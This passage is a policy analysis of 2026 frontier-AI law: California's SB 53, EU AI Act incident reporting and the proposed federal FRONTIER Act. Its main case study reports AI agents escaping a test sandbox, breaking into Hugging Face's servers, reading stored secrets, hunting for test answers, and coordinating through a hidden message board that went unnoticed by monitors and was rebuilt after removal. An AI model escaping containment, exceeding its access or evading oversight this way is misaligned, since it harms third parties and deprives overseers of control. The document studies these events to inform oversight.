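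The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both its promise and its risk rating, but no one could determine from those documents how autonomous the model was.

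A similar complaint would be harder to bring now. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond the law. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the newer of the two, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and reserves the right to use "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold. Anthropic also keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary policy. A company that broke only its voluntary policy would probably not violate the duty to follow its SB 53 framework, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply.

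### Models used only inside companies

SB 53 requires no transparency report before a model is deployed, so a model could help build its successor before the public learns that the first model exists. Charnock and colleagues note that the law also does not specify what developers should tell OES about internal use in their quarterly summaries.

SB 53 also requires frameworks to address risks from internal use, such as a model circumventing oversight, but a company can describe these risks narrowly. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The law covers the risk that an employee uses an internal model to help make a biological weapon, but OpenAI's process might not.

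Charnock and colleagues want disclosure about any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining important computer systems, even if customers can use the same model. This makes sense because a model with access to the company's training systems can do more damage than the same model in a customer's chatbot. They propose four categories of disclosure:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosure |
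|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, relation to public models, share of computing used by internal models | Reveals research strategy, may intensify competition, and frequent testing is costly |
| Usage | Tasks, degree of autonomy, human review of changes to training | Reveals working methods or new uses to rivals, and may attract public or regulatory scrutiny |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat safeguards, scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Helps attackers find weaknesses, and poor results damage the company's reputation |
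| Governance | Prohibited uses, staff access, response to worrying behaviour | Discourages companies from examining themselves closely, and lets them excuse weak practices by pointing to worse rivals |

They think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. A company could also delay publishing information that would reveal a new model. They propose reports every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

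If companies cannot disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would have them start with four things: which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards they use, and what share of training changes human experts review.

Some companies already disclose some of this information. Anthropic reported that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex models. These examples suggest some disclosure is practical, but the companies chose which facts to release.

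Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify such reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. The argument is stronger for public frameworks than for confidential summaries, which journalists and rivals cannot compare with a company's conduct. Outside testing could provide a better check. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risks to cover several companies.

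In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, OpenAI asked California to extend the state's AI law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

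Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The legislature could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers, as it already does with most of SB 53.

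### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, asks which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. The first year's record shows why these choices matter. The state, like outsiders, may not know which companies the law covers. Readers also cannot easily compare OpenAI's security passage, which lists controls, with Anthropic's, which lists tests.

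Companies screen incidents before reporting them to the state. OpenAI, for example, investigates possible incidents under an internal response plan and then decides whether the law requires a report. If it reports that a model deceived its developer, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) needs someone who can read the model's logs and tell whether the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. OES also needs security investigators for other cases and someone to compare each quarterly summary with the previous one.

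The state has to recruit these specialists from a small field. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the earlier California Report, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the Carnegie project, has moved to OpenAI.

Singer and colleagues support SB 53 as a first step but want California to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research. They also say the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident makes that difficult.

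The public does not know how many incidents developers reported to OES in 2026, or whether every large developer sent its summaries of internal use. OES must produce its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, but SB 53 does not require a public version of the internal-use summaries. Because the law covers so few companies, even an anonymised description could identify the developer, so OES may have to leave out useful details. If the summary lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether the year was safe or whether serious events fell outside the law's definition.

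## The security incidents of summer 2026 and Europe's first enforcement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The two cases came shortly before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and by the end of August the office had used them for the first time.

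### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to measure how well they could carry out cyberattacks. During the tests, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to the released GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that, according to OpenAI, the models went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests.

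They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

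| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the break-in emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| Weekend of 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has informed law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials it has found, and realises that its models were the attackers |
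| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

In a talk summarised in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI staff gave the dates on which the company learned what had happened. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising that its own models were behind it.

No law required OpenAI to tell the public, but staying silent would have been difficult because Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The first announcement left many questions open. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date.

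Providers of models with systemic risk had been required to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, OpenAI told the Commission no later than 21 July, about a day after it made the connection. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that the company reported the case to the AI Office. Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

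### The warnings in May

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in appeared more than two months earlier. Agents meant to work separately had begun leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems and sharing ways around their restrictions. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank CEP, reports that after OpenAI found and removed this message board, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour had missed it, and staff noticed only when unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage.

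A regulator would have learned more from a report at that stage than from one in July, but probably nobody was required to report then. The EU code of practice does not require a separate report for a near miss, and three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm.

The outside review does not fill this gap either. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack and the days just before it, but leaves out most of the time in which OpenAI could have prevented it.

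### Incidents that the developers did not always report

On 30 July, Anthropic announced the three intrusions by its models, some of which dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributed them to misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations of Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic's public announcement was voluntary, as OpenAI's had been, but the earlier notice to the Commission may have been legally required, depending on how serious the intrusions were and which models the Act covers.

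In September, outsiders revealed two older OpenAI incidents. One involved DseWiki, a German wiki that developers edit. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), four security researchers traced 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents stored results on the site, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

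The other concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The company said it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Notice to the AI Office |
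|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Yes |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | Briefed before the announcement |
| DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | Independent researchers, by 7 September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | May | Independent researchers on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |

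Two statements by the Commission conflict over whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case. On 7 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier, answering questions about the German site, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had never reported the case. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, which would reconcile the two accounts.

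Euractiv infers from this pattern that OpenAI reads the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act leaves some room for that reading, since a defaced wiki can be restored and an unsuccessful attack may do no damage. But a regulator that had received all three reports could have seen that agents were escaping from the same company's tests over months. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced a voluntary internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

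### The Hugging Face case under each definition

California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident but takes effect only in January 2027, so its result is hypothetical. For the EU, the table includes the four outcomes listed in the EU AI Act and the cybersecurity breaches that the Commission has added for general-purpose models.

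| Kind of incident | Would the break-in qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| **California and New York** | | |
| Access to or theft of model weights | No | Nobody appears to have died or been injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| Loss of control of a model | No | Nobody appears to have died or been injured |
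| Deception of the developer | Uncertain | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and how much danger this revealed |
| **European Union** | | |
| Death or serious harm to health | No | Nobody appears to have been hurt |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | The type of victim, and whether the disruption was irreversible |
| Breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | Uncertain | What customer data the agents reached |
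| Serious harm to property or the environment | Uncertain | Whether damage to data and servers is serious enough |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if the Act covers the models | The Commission's guidelines |

The loss-of-control item describes what happened at Hugging Face better than any other item in the American laws. OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment and attacked another company without anyone telling them to. But the item applies only if someone is killed or injured. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's computers and delayed an urgent operation, and a patient had been injured as a result, the incident would have been reportable, even if the models had otherwise behaved in the same way.

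That leaves deception of the developer, which has three conditions. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents circumvented controls and communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, but circumventing a control does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer. Küsters writes that some of the models' written reasoning apparently acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, so the main problem was finding those passages among millions of records, not concealment.

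Second, the deception must have taken place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to make the models deceive OpenAI's staff. OpenAI could reply that all of this happened during an evaluation, but a court that read the exception literally would probably not apply it.

The last condition is that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents gained administrative control over several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. But a break-in at one software company falls short of the casualties or damage that the law counts as catastrophic. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the incident meets the condition, and the AI developer makes the first judgement.

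SB 53 does not exclude unreleased models from incident reporting. Its reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, applies to any of a developer's frontier models and requires the reporting form to cover whether an incident involved internal use. The research model would still have to exceed 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol does not establish whether it did. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days from 20 July. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

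New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. The state would have had a much easier case under the December 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which did not require an injury, because it would have had to argue only about the level of risk.

### Why the European definition reaches further

The cybersecurity category in the EU guidelines requires neither an injury nor a particular type of victim. It covers the agents' breaches of both OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. Even if OpenAI argued that the category was meant only for attacks on the provider, the 956 exposed secrets would still qualify. The code of practice's five-day limit for a first report expired on 25 July if counted from 20 July, or on 24 July if counted from the discovery of the internal attack.

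A successful court challenge by OpenAI to this category would depend on the Act's own list, and DLA Piper (2025) finds many of the list's terms undefined or vague.

Critical infrastructure is the least promising of these. Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share models, is important to the AI industry, but its failure would not leave people without electricity or medical care. The disruption must also be both serious and irreversible. A power cut would count as serious much more easily than an outage at Hugging Face, but it might not count as irreversible if engineers restored the supply within hours.

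Property damage is harder to judge. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems lists the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage as factors, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The draft was not written for general-purpose models, so it offers only an analogy. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers but could not undo the copying of its private code, and it is unclear whether a lost secret counts as damaged property.

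The answer on fundamental rights changed as the investigation continued. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, then added findings about customer content on 27 July. If that content included personal data, the incident might have breached European data protection duties, which OpenAI could not have assessed on 21 July. Follow-up reports matter because an incident that looks minor at the reporting deadline may look serious a week later.

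Whether an incident must be reported can also depend on where the victim is. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists access to a Medicare portal among the incidents involving OpenAI's rogue agents. The portal was Australian, and the access dates from June. Suppose the agents had read patients' records there. The European branch on fundamental rights protects duties under EU law, which would seldom cover an Australian patient's records at an Australian agency. California's definition would not count a loss of privacy, wherever it happened. The incident would clearly be reportable only under the European cybersecurity category, and only if the Act covered the models.

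### Whether the Act covers a model nobody has released

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service (quoted in Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market.

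That argument works well for the research model but not for everything OpenAI was testing. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and that OpenAI had already released it in Europe. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before a release, so it doesn't obviously cover tests on a product that customers can already buy. OpenAI could still argue that the research model did most of the damage, but the Act counts incidents that a model "directly or indirectly" leads to, so a supporting role might be enough.

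A second argument relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be closed. Although the agents did act in the real world, the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data. This suggests a deliberate trial, whereas OpenAI had intended a closed test. On the most natural reading, a developer that planned a risky public trial would have to report an accident but one that lost control of a private trial would not, which is an odd result.

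The third argument concerns models that a company uses internally. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that the provider sells or puts into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that leading developers do this with internal models by integrating them into systems and giving them tools and permissions. On this reading, the Act could cover a model that a company's engineers use to write code, even if no customer can access it.

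The recital has an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would rely on that exception, though this is harder if the internal model helps build the next commercial one. Apollo Research also accepts that Article 2(8) excludes activities before any deployment, whether internal or external. So it would matter whether OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for ordinary work or only testing it.

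The Commission's guidelines offer some support for wider coverage because they count further training as work on the same model. If OpenAI made the research model by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, the Commission could call it a new version of a released model. OpenAI has said the two are comparable in scale, but that does not show that they share a training run. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, which would be strange if everything before release were exempt. A developer would probably answer that this duty begins once the model is on the market and then covers its earlier development.

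*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The paper's view seems right, mainly because the incident involved a released model. If the next escape involves only an unreleased model, the Commission will have to rely on the weaker arguments. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office does not settle whether reporting was required, since a company can report as a precaution and dispute its duty later.

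Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the position through the code of practice, new guidance or a separate reporting mechanism. He compares the problem with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. The comparison is apt because developers run their most demanding tests before release, when a model is least familiar and its safeguards may be off. A rule requiring a report only when a test affects somebody outside the company would be enough to close the gap, and researchers would not have to file a form each time a model misbehaved inside a sealed environment. But guidelines cannot override an exemption in the Act, so if the courts read Article 2(8) broadly, the Act would have to be amended.

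### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August, based on an interview with Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, that the requests had gone out that week, so Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right.

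The questions on safety covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how providers protect their models and the physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. Virkkunen later added that this included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators receive, and what the provider does with safety recommendations from outside.
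- **Monitoring:** how the provider watches what people do with a model after its release.

A second set of questions, on copyright and the public summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler writes that only providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55. Some later reports wrongly suggest that all the companies faced the security questions too. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months.

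She did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. Constantin (2026) relays in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had received requests after voluntarily handing over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, but had not verified this independently. Virkkunen again did not name the companies when she spoke about the requests in Dublin on 14 October. "Investigating" may also overstate what has happened, because a request for information comes before any formal proceedings.

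### Whether companies had to reply

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion. In several areas of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request but must answer one that the Commission issues by formal decision. According to Mondaq, such a rule applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built on the provider's own model. Under that rule, a company can decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer.

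Providers had to reply to the August requests because the requests concerned general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the provider of such a model "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. Before August, Virkkunen had explained that requests for information would "become mandatory" once the office had its full powers, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

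A company that does not answer the first request would probably get a second one. Euractiv describes this as the next step, with a fine only if the company ignores the second request too. This seems to be enforcement policy, since Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine.

### How well the questions fit the incidents

The question about security concerns the central issue in the July incident, and it may let the AI Office avoid much of the argument over unreleased models. OpenAI must protect its released models and the infrastructure they depend on, whatever the Act says about research. If a test can expose credentials on the company's internal systems, the office can ask whether the weights of released models were at risk without first proving that the Act covers the model that caused the breach.

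The monitoring question fits less well. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have recognised the models' behaviour as unsafe. If that is true, OpenAI could describe excellent monitoring of its public products without explaining why it failed to notice the same behaviour in its research environment. The AI Office would need to ask how a company monitors models during training and testing, and Article 2(8) gives the company its best reason to refuse to answer that question.

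External evaluation raises a similar problem. The outside reviewers at OpenAI got access to an incident only after it was over, and only for a period the company had chosen. A useful answer would explain who can examine the test environment beforehand and whether anyone outside the company can set the scope of the review.

### What has followed

The Commission had prepared for cases where written answers are not enough. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission will gain access to a model for its own evaluation, choose independent experts and run proceedings that could end in a fine. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also gives providers the right to see the file and comment on preliminary findings. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model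 testing.

Early in September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. Regnier said that reports had to accurately describe the measures a company proposed to take, and the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor such models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

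No fine or compulsory model evaluation is known to have resulted from the requests. One reason to expect slow progress is that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to the headline of the Agence Europe article. They have to read replies from several of the world's largest developers while handling Model Reports, notifications and new incidents. The replies are confidential, so outsiders may not learn how OpenAI or Anthropic answered unless the Commission opens proceedings or the companies publish their answers.

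## Federal proposals and the dispute over state law, December 2025 to December 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no federal AI law required the company to tell the US government. The Trump administration had spent the previous winter opposing state laws that imposed such duties. By the end of 2026, members of both parties in Congress had proposed federal duties, some stricter than any state's, and were debating whether these should replace the state laws or add to them.

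### Executive Order 14365

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, as quoted in Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

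Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

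An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

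The Justice Department and xAI sued over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. No court is known to have accepted the commission's theory, which would be harder to use against California's SB 53 because Congress has not enacted a scheme for frontier models.

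### The letter against Utah's HB 286

The White House had more success with a letter opposing HB 286, a Utah bill much like SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that train models above 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

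On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". No one on a House committee opposed the bill, but it never passed the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session. He will do so from the state Senate, having beaten a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

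### Voluntary access before release

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change in the administration's tone to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. He writes that until then, officials had dismissed national security concerns about AI and mainly tried to preempt state safety laws.

In early June Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week.

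Thirty days is enough for useful tests, since the EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of model testing. But developers can decline to take part if they expect bad results, or offer less time if they are racing a competitor.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would bar states from regulating how developers build AI models for three years. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. These duties would also expire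 after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft would also have given $300 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would be harmful overall. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the freeze. They warned that technology companies would use it to challenge state measures in court.

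Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment that week as the kind of incident that should not stay secret.

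### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
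| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Published framework, annual audit, registration and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

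Revenue and spending include those of affiliates and are recalculated every month. A fast-growing company would therefore take on the heavier duties much sooner than under SB 53, which uses the previous calendar year's revenue. The second tier's revenue test averages less than $17 million a year, so the spending test matters more. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would still avoid most duties, as it would in California.

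The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds but not lower them. This limit is strange because the bill directs officials to consider improvements in training methods, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a dangerous model needed only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the threshold.

### Frameworks, audits and registration

The framework duty resembles California's, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so a company could no longer decide entirely for itself how much to promise. The framework would have to explain how the company protects "nonpublic" model weights. That term clearly covers the weights of a model that customers use online, while SB 53's "unreleased" leaves their coverage slightly uncertain.

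The federal bill's annual audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including the redacted public report. The bill seems to give officials more information than Illinois does, because a developer that redacts a publication must send the Under Secretary a full copy. But the audit clause entitles officials only to a redacted report, so the sponsors would need to settle which rule applies.

Large developers would register every year, giving much the same details as New York requires, and the Under Secretary would publish the list. Outsiders could then see which companies accept that they are covered, which nobody can do under California's law. The penalty for operating without registration would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

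For other violations, any frontier developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. In California, a large developer would owe at most $1 million for one violation, and a smaller one would owe nothing.

The bill is narrower than California's SB 53 on false statements. It penalises them only in registration statements, the largest developers' reports on their outside assessments, and transparency reports. For transparency reports, the developer must have known that the statement was inaccurate. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The bill also has no whistleblower section and no duties for operators of computing clusters.

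### Incident reports and stolen weights

The bill lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, but for two of them it removes the condition that death or injury result.

| | California, SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of weights | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Always reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Always reportable |
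| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |

In the earlier example of a harmless theft of weights discovered on 1 June, California would receive no report, but the Under Secretary would receive one by 4 June, two days before the EU code's deadline.

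The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as loss of control if at least one of the models involved exceeded 10^26 operations. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its models were responsible, so its report would have been due on 23 July, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill.

Removing the injury condition could bring the office a large number of minor reports. The bill makes no exception for trivial cases of unauthorised access, such as an engineer opening a file of weights without permission. It also does not define loss of control. In May, OpenAI's agents rebuilt a message board that the company had removed, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that qualifies. The Under Secretary could help by publishing examples.

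Another House bill, from June 2026, covers reporting of dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act does not treat the discovery of such a capability as an incident, so if a large developer found in testing that its model could help design a weapon, officials would normally learn of it from the next quarterly summary or the transparency report at release.

### Licensed verification for the largest developers

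Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence. It would check whether the company follows its own rules, as an auditor does, and also judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work would cover models that the company uses only internally.

At least every six months, the organisation sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before officials read it. If a report arrived on 1 March, the company would have until 15 March to explain how it would fix any problems. The organisation would give its opinion on that plan within a week. By 31 March, the company would have to send the Under Secretary its full response and publish a redacted copy of the report.

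If the organisation finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Under the bill, a model's safeguards are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass under a simple calculation. Many people would not accept that gamble, especially if the benefits went mostly to the developer's customers. The bill neither requires nor excludes this calculation.

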